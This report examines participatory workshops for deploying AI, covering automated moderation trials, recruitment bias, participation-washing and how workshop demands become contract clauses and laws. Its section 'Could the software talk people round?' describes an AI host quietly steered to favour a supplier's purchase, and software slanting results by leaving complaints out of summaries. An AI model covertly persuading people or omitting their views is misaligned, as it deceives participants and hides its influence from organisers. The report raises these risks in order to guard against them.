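*AI-Supported Participatory Workshops* (Tomitsch, Fredericks and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops in which participants played community representatives and had to reach a joint decision in an imagined crisis. AI helped with collaboration and decisions, and also represented non-human parties. Using AI to represent a river, for example, is reasonable because no participant can speak as the river, and representing it may stop the group from forgetting it. However, the demands made on the river's behalf come from a language model and whoever instructed it, so the group should treat them as a prompt for discussion and not as testimony.

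Using AI to speak for participants is riskier, because they could have spoken for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that software can already combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. That is a real obstacle for busy shift workers. *Agora* stays closer to actual people by basing its AI characters on human voices, and uses these characters to teach people how to find consensus.

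If the home-care organisers used a chatbot to play a client with dementia, it would probably complain about strangers at the door, because many clients do. Its answers wouldn't include local facts, such as that a particular client sleeps until eleven and hides her tablets in the teapot. Such facts are a main reason for inviting clients. The client's daughter could supply them, and telephoning her is cheaper than using the chatbot. If organisers use a stand-in anyway, they should label its contributions and leave them out of any vote or count.

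### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

The best evidence on automated moderation comes from a 2023 experiment in Finland, in which 671 people discussed four citizens' initiatives (proposals that citizens submit to parliament) on fuel taxes and drugs. The organisers randomly assigned each person to discuss them face to face with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation.

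Lovio, writing for Sitra, one of the organisers, reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Support grew for legalising cannabis and for a trial of permitted drug use, and fell for lower fuel tax and for ending the duty on diesel. Kimmo Grönlund, one of the professors who ran the experiment, said the setting did not seem to have much effect on opinions or on how participants experienced the discussion. Lovio gives no results on learning, so the similar shifts in opinion don't show that people learned equally much in each setting.

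The automated moderator was not a chatbot. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the Stanford platform they built, which hosted 266 of the Finns in 28 online rooms. In its standard set-up:

- Participants join a visible queue to speak and get 45 seconds per turn, although anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds.
- Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private message inviting them to speak.
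- The screen shows arguments for and against that the organisers have checked in advance, and some of the private messages quote the one people have discussed least.
- Participants can vote to move on, and the software moves the group on if it runs well over time.
- AI transcribes the discussion and flags possible abuse, but a human supervisor decides what to do about it.

Human moderators in this kind of event are supposed to stay neutral and say little. The experiment therefore suggests that a queue, a clock and a well-prepared agenda can replace such a moderator when people are judging defined proposals. It doesn't test whether software can help a group that has no proposals yet. It also wouldn't reveal a bias in the experts or the agenda if all three settings shared that bias.

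In a second randomised trial, in Nepal in 2025, 268 people discussed farm policy on the platform using audio only. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there despite greater technical difficulties.

The prepared arguments are the main weakness for a futures workshop. If the council's agenda for the home-care software included no argument for doing without it, the private messages would never prompt anyone to consider that option.

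More active software identifies missing arguments itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex added arguments that the group had not mentioned. This widened the range of arguments, even when the bot was labelled as AI, so organisers have no good reason to hide that such a bot is AI. They would still have to check whether it also supplies arguments against the use of AI.

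### Tool, co-host or host

The software's level of authority may matter as much as its task. Wang and Dow (2026) distinguish three roles for it in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*. They base the risks of each role on earlier research about meetings, interviews and trust in machines, and haven't compared the roles in an experiment. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the home-care workshop.

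| Role | Example | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, seen only by the facilitator | Suggests asking a care worker what happens when a client falls | Leaves the conversation to people | Its suggestions decide which stories get told in detail |
| Co-host, seen by everyone | Posts a summary of the complaints before lunch | Can draw in quiet people and keep order | People treat the summary as official, or feel watched and stop disagreeing |
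| Host, in charge of the session | Decides who speaks and when the subject changes | Runs many groups in the same way | A mistake redirects the whole session, and people may resent taking orders from software |

The software's form also affects how people respond to it. People can ignore a line of text, while a voice interrupts them and carries more authority, and an on-screen figure may make them even more self-conscious. The Stanford platform is a host under this scheme because it controls turns and time, but it has no character, and the group can vote to move on. Wang and Dow cite research showing that people object less to algorithms they have some control over, which may be one reason the Finns liked the platform.

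A tool that only the facilitator sees is probably the safest choice for keeping the conversation natural, but it is also the hardest for participants to question. If the software keeps suggesting follow-up questions about better rotas and never about cancelling the contract, participants will notice the facilitator's interest in rotas but not the software's influence on the questions.

### Could the software talk people round?

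Chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and an AI host would have participants' full attention on one subject for hours. If the supplier of the home-care software also provided the host, the host's instructions could favour the purchase without anyone in the room knowing. Organisers should therefore ask to see the instructions and publish them with the workshop's results.

The Finnish result gives little reassurance here because the Stanford software avoids taking positions, like the restrained facilitators in Tanzania. Wang and Dow also warn that people often find it hard to judge how far to trust an automated partner, so participants may defer to a host that sounds confident or ignore sensible guidance.

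Software can also distort a workshop's result without changing anyone's mind, by leaving a complaint out of a summary or a park out of a picture. Comparing participants' opinions before and after the workshop would not reveal either omission.

Software can also give every group the same slant. If one program runs all 30 groups, comparing them won't reveal its bias, whereas comparing groups run by 30 different facilitators might reveal theirs. Using a different model or a human facilitator in some groups would make such a comparison possible.

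### What organisers gain, and who is left out

Some of the savings come from meeting online and have little to do with AI. Gelauff and colleagues note that an online event has no travel, hotel or catering costs, though organisers still have to recruit and pay participants. Automation also saves the cost of moderators, and Kaisa Herne, another of the Finnish researchers, called the automated version considerably less expensive. But the platform normally needs several supervisors and someone on a help desk. A council could save a lot if it runs 50 groups, but would save little if it has 18 participants and a free room.

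The largest event on the platform, in December 2022, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries and was about bullying in virtual worlds. It ran in 19 languages, but each room used only one, so speakers of different languages didn't talk to each other. AI translation could change that, and *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) lists it among the jobs that either software or people can do. AI translation would be useful in a place like Snohomish County, where many languages are spoken in the schools. It will help least with languages that have little written material, such as Afrikaaps in Ocean View. At the science museum, the image software couldn't write even Japanese properly, and a facilitator remarked that it "seems to be better at English after all".

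Meeting online makes it easier for carers and people with health problems to attend, but harder for anyone without a quiet room, a good connection or confidence with computers. Gelauff and colleagues suggest paying for internet access or childcare and offering training. They admit that they have found no online substitute for coffee breaks and shared meals, where people get to know each other. That loss would matter most in a workshop meant to form a group that keeps working together afterwards.

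Brookings' *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?* (2026) presents a working group's question of whether AI could help communities that host data centres reach better shared decisions. Residents may have to read hundreds of pages on water, noise and electricity before a hearing. AI tools could summarise and translate these documents, then sort thousands of comments after the hearing. But some residents will refuse to use AI to discuss a data centre because the AI itself runs in one, and they are likely to be among the project's firmest opponents. If the organisers offer no paper form or human note-taker, the summary of comments will overstate support for the data centre.

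## Whom do the results speak for?

A small workshop can show which concerns exist in a community, but not how common they are. Suppose three of the 12 residents at a workshop dread having to explain themselves to an AI system at the housing office. The council can't conclude that a quarter of all residents feel this way. Even if it had picked the 12 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 57%.

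Often an organiser only needs to know the range of concerns. If a valley has no phone signal, for example, one care worker is enough to report it. But if the council wants to know how many people would accept location tracking in return for a cheaper service, it needs a survey, and the workshop can supply the questions for it.

### The chance of hearing a rare concern

Suppose 5% of residents hold a particular concern and the organisers pick 12 residents at random. The chance that none of the 12 holds it is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%. With three such groups, or 36 people, that chance rises to about 84%.

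| Share of residents with the concern | One group of 12 | Three groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% | Over 99% |

A small workshop will therefore pick up most common concerns but miss many rare ones, some of which may be serious. Organisers who want to hear a concern from at least two people, in case the first was joking or mistaken, need a larger group. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, calculate that 29 participants give an 80% chance of hearing a concern at least twice if 10% of people hold it.

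Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that such calculations force a quantitative logic onto exploratory research, and they fear that funders will use them to judge studies. The calculation suits experiences a resident either has or hasn't had, such as trouble with the council's phone line, better than a theme like "loss of dignity", which a researcher puts together from many different remarks.

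How much each person says also matters. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, examined 28 sets of lists in which people had named everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits or frightening things. Ten people's full lists contained 95% of the most prominent items, but three answers from each person contained only 53%. A facilitator who asks for everyone's "top three worries" may similarly miss a lot.

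Researchers often keep holding groups until new ones add few ideas. In *Perceptions on the use of pricing strategies to stimulate healthy eating*, 59 residents of deprived Dutch neighbourhoods met in seven groups, and the first six produced 94% of the ideas. That percentage counts only ideas those residents raised, so it doesn't show what people who never came would have added. Only one group was for Moroccan immigrants, so concerns specific to them could come up in only one session.

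### Volunteers and silent participants

The calculation assumes that organisers select people at random and that anyone with the concern speaks up. Neither is usually true. Suppose people with the concern are half as likely to attend as everyone else, and half of those who attend say nothing about it. One group of 12 then has a 14% chance of hearing the concern instead of 46%, and three groups have a 37% chance instead of 84%. If everyone with the concern works nights and the workshops are in the evening, holding more workshops at that time will not raise the chance of hearing it.

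Recruiting volunteers can also make a concern easier to find. If 5% of the population holds a concern and those people are three times as likely as others to volunteer, a group of 12 has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But they will make up about 14% of participants on average. Volunteers can therefore help identify what might go wrong with a system, but they are a very poor basis for estimating how many people object to it.

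### Ten registrations and one arrival

*When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes three workshops on fairness in AI hiring tools. Fourteen people came to the one for AI practitioners. The second was for people aged roughly 18 to 35 who weren't AI experts and came from groups that might face discrimination in hiring. Ten registered, but only one person was in the room at the starting time.

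Munarini extended the welcome period, and over the next 40 minutes three more people arrived, two of whom had not registered. At least eight of the ten who had signed up stayed away. Nobody was paid, and the workshop wasn't part of a larger event. The registration form asked for a nickname and no contact details, so that people wary of surveillance would feel able to sign up. This meant nobody could send a reminder to anyone who had registered.

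Four people attended one youth session, so Munarini turned the small-group exercises into one long conversation. One participant offered to help run the next youth session, which drew 11 people. That session was part of a larger event, so the event, the new co-facilitator or luck could each explain the better turnout. The session for practitioners was also part of a larger event, and Munarini recommends this approach because an audience has already registered. Other suggestions include calendar files and anonymous confirmations, which can remind people without collecting their names.

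Munarini concludes that the diversity of participants matters more than their number. The four participants came from different backgrounds, and each had time to talk at length. But if 5% of people share a concern, a random group of four would include one of them only about 19% of the time. The organisers also advertised on LinkedIn and Instagram, and those who registered worked in or had studied fields such as law, business and engineering, so their views are a poor guide to what young people looking for warehouse work think of hiring software.

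### Who each invitation misses

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed how 37 AI projects had found their participants. Most recruited through organisations, and several left out so much detail that the reviewers couldn't classify their methods. All five researchers they interviewed relied heavily on personal networks. One sometimes approached strangers instead, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". (The reviewers found their own interviewees among researchers they already knew, as they acknowledge.)

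| Invitation | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | People with free time and strong views | People who don't see it, can't come or doubt that it matters |
| Community organisation | People who trust the organisation, including some who would ignore a council letter | Residents with no ties to it, or who have fallen out with its leaders |
| Lottery | A cross-section of those willing to accept | People missing from the address list, and everyone who declines |
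| Union | Members, who may feel safer than if the employer had invited them | Non-members, often including agency, informal and younger workers |

No study has compared all four on the same AI system, so parts of the table are inferred. Unions recognise the gap in union recruitment, since many of their own foresight workshops were about how to attract young and informal workers.

Choosing participants by lottery doesn't guarantee a representative group, because most people decline the invitation. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 assemblies and similar events that reported one. Those who decline may dislike public meetings, feel unqualified or expect the authorities to ignore the result. If they also tend to distrust AI, the assembly will be too favourable to it. Lotteries that draw names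 from official lists can also miss immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote.

Organisers can balance the group by age, gender and other visible characteristics, as Snohomish County's did, but they can't balance it by distrust unless they measure it. Without any balancing, the group can be even less representative. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no balanced selection or reserved seats, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education.

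Assemblies are also too small to balance many characteristics at once. To include at least one person from every combination of two gender categories and four other characteristics with five categories each, organisers would need 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 people, while the median assembly has 40. Even if nobody refused to take part, a random 40 people could easily show anything from 45% to 75% support for a policy that 60% of the population favours. Once members start to influence each other, their final vote is no longer a survey.

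Spada and Peixoto suggest that organisers stop claiming to represent the whole population and recruit specific groups that existing institutions leave out. This suits AI deployment because organisers can often tell from the system whom to invite. If a council uses software to score homeless people, it needs homeless people in the workshop, and a lottery of all residents would hardly ever select one. FIDE's guide for organisers, *Including the underrepresented*, likewise accepts that lotteries alone are harder on disadvantaged people.

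One participant from a group with little power is probably too few. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a large public deliberation in which policy positions differed more in groups with Indigenous members than in groups without. The organisers concluded that a critical mass of people with little power adds something to the discussion. The Endowment also recommends inviting people through messengers they trust, which may help bring in several at once.

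### Who does the talking

People who do come won't all speak equally. In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, Young Jee Kim analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans, who discussed subjects such as voting rules and a wealth tax in 116 online groups over two days in 2021. Men, white participants and the most educated spoke longer and gave more reasons for their views, which traditional theories of deliberation count as good contributions. Men spoke about a third longer than women on the first day and about 50% longer on the second. Still, gender, race and education together explained only a few per cent of the differences in speaking time.

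Groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members in only about half of the cases, roughly what chance would produce. The views of the most vocal members had a clear overall effect on two of the eight subjects, and those effects went in opposite directions. However, most participants were students or graduates, and people with less education might find it harder to make their case in a group of local residents.

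This is less reassuring for a futures workshop than for a vote. Kim measured opinions with a survey that everyone filled in separately, whereas a workshop's main product is usually a list of ideas taken from what people said. Participants who talk more will supply more of that list, even if they persuade nobody. On the first day, 61 of the 589 participants never spoke, and those with less education were much more likely to be silent. A workshop that recorded only the conversation would have had nothing from them, which is another reason to begin with written cards.

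### Fear, money and time

Workers can have good reason to stay silent. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on six video workshops with 33 specialists in deciding what online platforms should remove. Taking part as a company's representative was risky, and potential participants feared retaliation or losing their jobs. Some participants used pseudonyms, and the researcher locked the shared documents after each session. To make people feel safe, the researcher also preferred to start with existing industry contacts, but this probably narrowed the range of views.

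Holding separate sessions can also protect participants. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes sessions about warning labels for online workers who handle disturbing material. The researchers met separately with workers, task designers and platform representatives, and passed selected comments between them without names. Workers could therefore respond to a platform's argument without facing its representatives, whereas workers in the clone workshops sat with managers.

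Nobody can promise anonymity inside a single company. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a workshop with eight employees, held during paid hours and led by a researcher who had an insider's position at the company. An outsider helped run it, and the researchers promised to publish only combined findings and to keep individual survey answers from the employer. These measures protect the participants, but if one of the eight objects to the whole project, the combined findings may not show it.

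For residents, the obstacles are more often money and time. Snohomish County's organisers paid members and provided childcare. In Ocean View, participants were paid, but half still dropped out, mainly because of caring duties and irregular shifts. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues argued that projects should also pay the community organisations, whose staff do much of the coordinating. According to Spada and Peixoto, nobody knows how much attendance at assemblies would rise if payments were higher, or whether higher payments would create a bias of their own.

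Language can exclude people even when they attend a workshop. Someone listening through an interpreter hears each remark late, and by the time she answers, the group may have moved on. A separate group in her own language would let her take part at normal speed, and the organisers could translate the cards afterwards.

### Participation-washing

An organisation can easily misrepresent attendance at its workshop as agreement with what it does next. Critics call this participation-washing. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers about it after seeing it in international development, business and city planning. When cities require a workshop before they approve a project, experts may hold one and ignore what people ask for. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions a French poster from May 1968 that starts with "I participate,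 you participate" and ends with "they profit".

Insiders also make this complaint. Two interviewees in *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, brought up the term as an obstacle to involving the public. Elstub and Khoban write in *Citizens' assemblies* that one of the most prominent criticisms of assemblies is how easily authorities co-opt them.

Critics object to both what organisers ask and what they record. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many projects take AI and its benefits for granted and invite only small improvements, so that taking part amounts to acquiescence. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American cases, including software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority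 and pointed to six meetings. The named participants were officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but no families whom the software would score.

Opponents of police facial recognition in Detroit did get to speak. In 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract for the technology. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated her objection to the whole system as one preference to weigh against the wishes of crime victims.

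The researchers chose cases to show different forms of the problem and read documents without interviewing officials, so their findings can't show how often the problem occurs or what the officials were thinking. A council can also listen carefully to an objection and reject it. The Allegheny case is harder to defend, because meetings without the families aren't evidence that the families agreed.

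Suspicion of participation-washing can distort the results. Suppose 40 of 100 care workers oppose scheduling software and the other 60 accept it. If six of those who accept it come to the workshop, but only two opponents do because the rest think the council has already decided, opponents will make up 25% of the workshop even though they are 40% of the workers.

Defenders of participation reply that organisers can build in the option to refuse. Munarini's workshops included "Question Zero", which asks whether anyone needs an AI system here at all. Pandey and Saxena want refusal to have legal force before any consultation starts, with an independent body to oversee it. They also want agencies to publish dissent and demands not to deploy a system. Oakland, their third case, comes closest to this because the council must consider an independent commission's advice before it approves surveillance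 technology. Even there, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a campaign group sued over documents it had requested but not received.

Other proposals try to make participation harder to ignore. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues for enforceable rights, such as triggers that pause a system, because consultation without such rights remains tokenistic. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that records what people contributed and how it influenced the system.

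A council with 18 workshop participants can do some of this at almost no cost by including "buy no software" among the options, publishing how many people chose it, and reporting how many people it invited and how many declined. Publishing dissent won't stop a purchase, but it makes it much harder for the council to claim that care workers consented, and it gives their union something to quote. If the council has already signed the contract, it should leave that option out and explain why, because holding a vote on a settled question would also be participation-washing.

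## How can workshop results become rules for deploying AI?

A workshop result becomes a rule for deploying AI once somebody has to follow it and somebody else can check whether they did. Few results leave the workshop in that form, because participants produce stories, drawings and short lists rather than contract terms. Someone has to rewrite the result as a condition, then attach it to a purchase, a law or an agreement while it can still affect the deployment. The home-care example is invented, so it can show how the rewriting works but not how well.

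### From a brass bell to a contract clause

The home-care group's story about the brass bell became the fourth demand on its list, that during visiting hours a person with the authority to change the rota answers the telephone. A council could meet that demand with one member of staff and still leave callers in a forty-minute queue. Turning the story into an enforceable rule takes six steps, and part of the story is lost at each one.

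| Step | Home-care version | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A bell in every kitchen rings in an office where somebody is always awake | – |
| Interest | When a visit goes wrong, a client can reach someone who will fix it | The comfort of knowing that someone is awake at night |
| Testable condition | From 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., someone who can change the rota answers at least 95% of calls within three minutes | Whether that person was kind, and clients who can't use a telephone |
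| Owner | The council's home-care manager, who publishes the call log every month | The supplier's share of the blame, if its software caused the calls |
| Trigger | Fewer than 90% of calls answered in time, two months running | One terrible call in a good month |
| Remedy | Office staff write the rota by hand until the line has met its target for a month | Any help for the client whose visit never came |
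| Review date | Six months after the software starts, with care workers and clients present | The views of clients who have died or moved away |

The facilitator finds the interest by asking the people who drew the bell what would go wrong without it. One might answer that nobody comes when a care worker is ill, and another that her mother lies awake worrying. A telephone line would address the first problem and night staff the second, so the facilitator should ask before the workshop ends.

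The trigger involves a trade-off that participants can judge if someone does the sums. Suppose the line gets 40 calls a month and normally answers 95% of them in time. Through bad luck alone, it will drop below 90% in about one month in 20. A rule that acted on a single bad month would sometimes send staff back to handwritten rotas for nothing. Two bad months in a row would occur by chance less than once in 400 tries. If the service really fell to 80%, the rule would catch it in the first two months about 85% of the time. The price is that clients put up with two bad months before anything happens. (The Snohomish members who argued over a 5% or 15% error limit would have needed similar sums, starting with how many cases an audit checks.)

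Staff can only take over the rota if somebody still knows how to write one, so the council would also have to pay people to practise. The client who sat waiting needs her own remedy too, such as a visit the same day, because fixing next month's telephone service won't help her.

A simple way to check the finished rule is to read it to the participant who rang three numbers and got an answering machine each time, and ask whether it would have helped her that day. If she says no, the wording no longer addresses the problem.

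Converting opinions into numbers can mislead even when every number is correct. *The urban right to AI*, Rashid Mushkani's 2026 doctoral thesis, describes an image generator that researchers tuned to the preferences of Montréal community groups. In a later workshop, residents compared its pictures with those of the untuned version. They preferred the tuned version in 700 comparisons and the untuned one in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A council could report that residents preferred the tuned version in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, or in only a third of all comparisons. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a reason for more discussion, which seems right, although some residents may have been tired or seen little difference.

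### What "keep it human" leaves open

If the home-care group had written "keep it human" on its list instead, everyone would have agreed, including the supplier, because a human presses the button that publishes the rota. The phrase can't work as a rule until someone specifies which decisions it covers and what the human has to do for each one.

| Decision | What a person has to do |
|---|---|
| Drafting next week's rota | Nothing at first, but the care team can change the draft |
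| Moving a visit by 15 minutes | Answer the telephone if the client objects |
| Cancelling a visit | Telephone the client, then decide |
| Recording a care worker as late | Hear her explanation before it goes on her record |
| Cutting a client's weekly hours | Decide, and give written reasons that the client can appeal against |

Human attention takes staff time, so the group has to choose where to require it. If the software proposes 30 cancellations a day and each call takes five minutes, the third line of the table alone takes two and a half hours of someone's day. The list also loses part of what the phrase meant, since a service can follow all five rules and still feel cold.

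A 2024 joint declaration on AI by the union federation UNI and three European banking employers' federations shows both good and bad drafting. According to Cantwell-Corn's *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, a report for the TUC, the federation of British unions, the declaration requires human oversight of decisions on hiring, promotion, performance evaluation and discipline, and lets workers challenge decisions made with AI. Naming the decisions is a big improvement on "keep it human", but the provisions Cantwell-Corn lists don't specify how carefully a person must review them. On surveillance, the declaration asks that monitoring be "limited, transparent, proportional", which a bank and its staff could interpret very differently.

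The Snohomish assembly's recommendation that people make all final decisions has the opposite problem. It covers every decision but needs a definition of "final". If a camera wrongly flags a number plate and the police stop the car, the driver may feel that the decision was made when the camera flagged the plate, well before any officer decided anything.

### Finding something to attach the rule to

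Even a well-written condition needs a legal or practical means of enforcement. A single list of conditions may need several, because a contract binds the supplier but not the managers who use its software.

| Route | Hook | When to use it | Use for the home-care list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not buying | Approval of the budget | Before the tender | Compare the software with a better rota made by staff |
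| Tender and contract | Specification, payment and termination clauses | Before bidders name a price | Travel times, and staff's power to change the rota |
| Impact assessment | A legal duty to assess risks | Before first use, then after changes | Limits on location records |
| Collective agreement | Bargaining between employer and union | Before introduction, and at each renewal | No use of location records for discipline, and paid time for the weekly meeting |
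| Local law | A vote of the council | Before the next purchase, as laws take months | Rules for all council software, such as telling people when it is in use |
| Standing board | Powers that the council gives it | From planning until the system is switched off | The unsettled question of whether a client may refuse a care worker |

#### Deciding not to buy

An organisation can turn down a purchase without a special law, most easily before the tender goes out. After that, officials have a timetable to keep and bidders have spent money on their offers. The TUC wants workers to take part from the time a public body defines the problem, through tender and design, to deployment. It also wants public bodies to build their own AI systems, and to buy them only when they can show that they lack the capacity to build them.

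Cantwell-Corn's warning is based on what happened at the Legal Aid Agency, which in 2016 introduced a system to automate the assessment of barristers' fee claims. Nobody consulted the caseworkers, who knew best what a correct claim looked like, and they had few ways to report problems afterwards. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the caseworkers. A union representative was central to identifying and eventually resolving the problem. Consulting staff might not have prevented every error, and the account comes from organisations that campaign for worker involvement.

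Workshops that lead an organisation to decide against a purchase are hard to identify, because few organisations announce what they didn't buy. Public refusals tend to be political decisions, such as the bans on facial recognition that Tawana Petty presented to Detroit's council as an example to follow.

#### Tenders and contracts

Mushkani argues that residents' "right to AI", a right to help govern the AI that shapes their city, must cover commissioning and procurement as well as feedback after deployment. Cities acquire many systems through contracts, which settle what the software may do, who can inspect it and how much changes cost before it is running. In his view, a city that can't audit a system, restrict its uses or renegotiate its goals has let a private infrastructure operate inside government.

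He proposes four kinds of contract terms:

- permitted and forbidden uses, so that a tool for finding broken pavements can't quietly become one for fining people
- access for auditors to documentation, test results and logs
- paid participation, with standards for recruitment and facilitation
- rules for updates, including agreed prices for audits and retraining, and conditions for pausing or ending the system

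The last term is easy to forget. Home-care software that doesn't rate care workers in January may start rating them after an update in June, and without such a term the council may have no say in the change. A pause could be triggered by use outside the approved scope, for instance, or by a cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm. Mushkani's worked example, a tool for auditing Montréal's pavements, is illustrative. It shows where the terms would fit in a city's routine but not whether suppliers would accept them.

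*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires suppliers to follow the city's rules on transparency, data and risk, and to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project. The city was still testing how to judge whether suppliers had done so. This approach could leave a supplier running the workshops about its own product. It would be safer if the council chose the facilitators and the contract required the supplier to attend, answer questions and price any proposed changes.

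#### Impact assessments

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. High-risk systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

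The assessment duty hasn't started yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national supervisors were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. The assessment duty is in the same chapter as these rules, so it should start then too.

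The amendment kept the assessment but reduced the paperwork. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations may refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment that already covers the same issues. Systems already in use before the start date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must take steps to comply regardless. A private company therefore has some incentive to install its software before December 2027.

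For workshops, the main weakness of Article 27 is that it doesn't require an organisation to consult the people affected. The organisation has to describe who they are, what could happen to them and how they can complain, but a consultant could write all of that alone. Employers will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. But an employer can inform workers without consulting them, and a careless one might consider an email the day before enough.

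Existing EU data protection law is slightly more useful here, because an organisation carrying out a data protection assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". A council in the EU could hold its workshop during that assessment and include the results, then reuse them in the fundamental-rights assessment when that becomes compulsory in 2027.

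The Act would probably treat the home-care software as high-risk if it assigns visits according to care workers' behaviour or personal traits, or if it monitors their performance. A simple route planner probably wouldn't be high-risk.

The TUC wants Britain to require employers to assess a system's effects on workers before deployment and to consult them. That would suit the home-care group's demands better than Article 27 does, but it's only a proposal.

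#### Collective agreements

A union can complain a year later that the employer broke its promises, which workshop participants can rarely do. Unions can also trade one demand for another, for example by accepting the software in return for shorter hours.

Under the banking declaration, European organisations set the framework, national ones adapt it to national law, and companies put it into practice. The signatories planned a full evaluation towards the end of their 2025–2026 work programme. Until a bank adopts the terms, the declaration is mainly a text its union can cite.

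In Britain, the TUC wants to extend the statutory procedure for recognising a union to cover the introduction of new technology. At present a union may first have to argue that AI is a proper subject for negotiation. Collective bargaining also leaves out clients, who would have no representative if the council and the union negotiated over whether clients may refuse a care worker.

#### Local laws and standing boards

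A local law can apply to every purchase, so residents don't have to contest each product separately. In the United States, a campaign backed by the American Civil Liberties Union has given local organisers model laws that put police surveillance technology under public oversight. Saxena and colleagues report that at least 20 jurisdictions had passed such laws by 2021, and that the laws slowed police purchases and brought community leaders into evaluations that usually happen out of public view. Slower purchasing leaves time to hold a workshop, though it doesn't necessarily lead to better purchases.

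Laws are poorly suited to details that change, such as what to do when an update adds a feature. Mushkani proposes leaving these to standing panels of 12 to 18 residents, chosen to reflect the city's diversity and paid for their time. They would meet about four times a year to review complaints and monitoring reports. Council staff could advise but not vote. A panel of 15 would take up about 60 days of residents' time a year, not counting reading at home. The experience of Oakland's unstaffed volunteer commission suggests that a board needs employees as well as powers.

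*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed involving citizens throughout a system's life. They would help define the problem, then take part in design, building, launch and maintenance, and affected communities would have a right of veto. Involving citizens throughout helps catch changes that nobody foresaw at the first meeting. The proposal rests on a literature review and four three-hour workshops with 20 people: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. Relying on so many professionals is a little awkward for a plan meant to move power to affected communities. One participant pointed out that monthly meetings are sustainable only if the budget covers childcare and travel, which applies to any standing body.

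### Tracing a comment to a decision

When a council handles hundreds of comments through several routes, people lose track of what happened to theirs. Residents of one American city told researchers that their feedback seemed to vanish. *Voice to Vision* (Hughes, Overney and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to solve this problem, built with city planners and residents of a neighbourhood that was getting a new plan.

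The system stores about 3,000 comments, including some 440 voice recordings, each on its own card. Planners link the cards to the plan's goals and strategies. A resident can open a goal to see which comments the planners cited for it, or open a comment to see which goals and strategies it is linked to. If planners didn't use a comment, the public website shows a reason, such as that it was outside the project's scope. The home-care council could do this with 60 cards and a spreadsheet.

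The researchers put the public website online for six weeks during the planning process and evaluated the two halves of the system with a total of 24 people. Planners liked being able to find connections across many comments. Residents valued seeing their neighbours' views and the work behind the plan, but kept asking how this would lead to action. One resident noticed that many commenters were homeowners worried about taxes, although local conversations about housing had focused on affordable flats for years.

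Planners resisted a stricter version. One objected to tying "every recommendation" to a finding from residents, saying that planning is more nuanced than that. The objection is fair, because some good recommendations come from engineers or the fire service. A label such as "staff proposal" would address it by showing where those recommendations came from.

A link between a comment and a goal also doesn't prove that the comment influenced the goal. Residents had already given most of their comments when the project began, so planners could attach supporting comments to goals they would have chosen anyway. To show influence, a council should publish its draft before the workshop, then mark and explain every later change. For example, if the home-care tender allowed location tracking all day on 1 March but only at the start and end of visits on 1 April, readers could at least see that the rule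 had changed.

### How often do results change anything?

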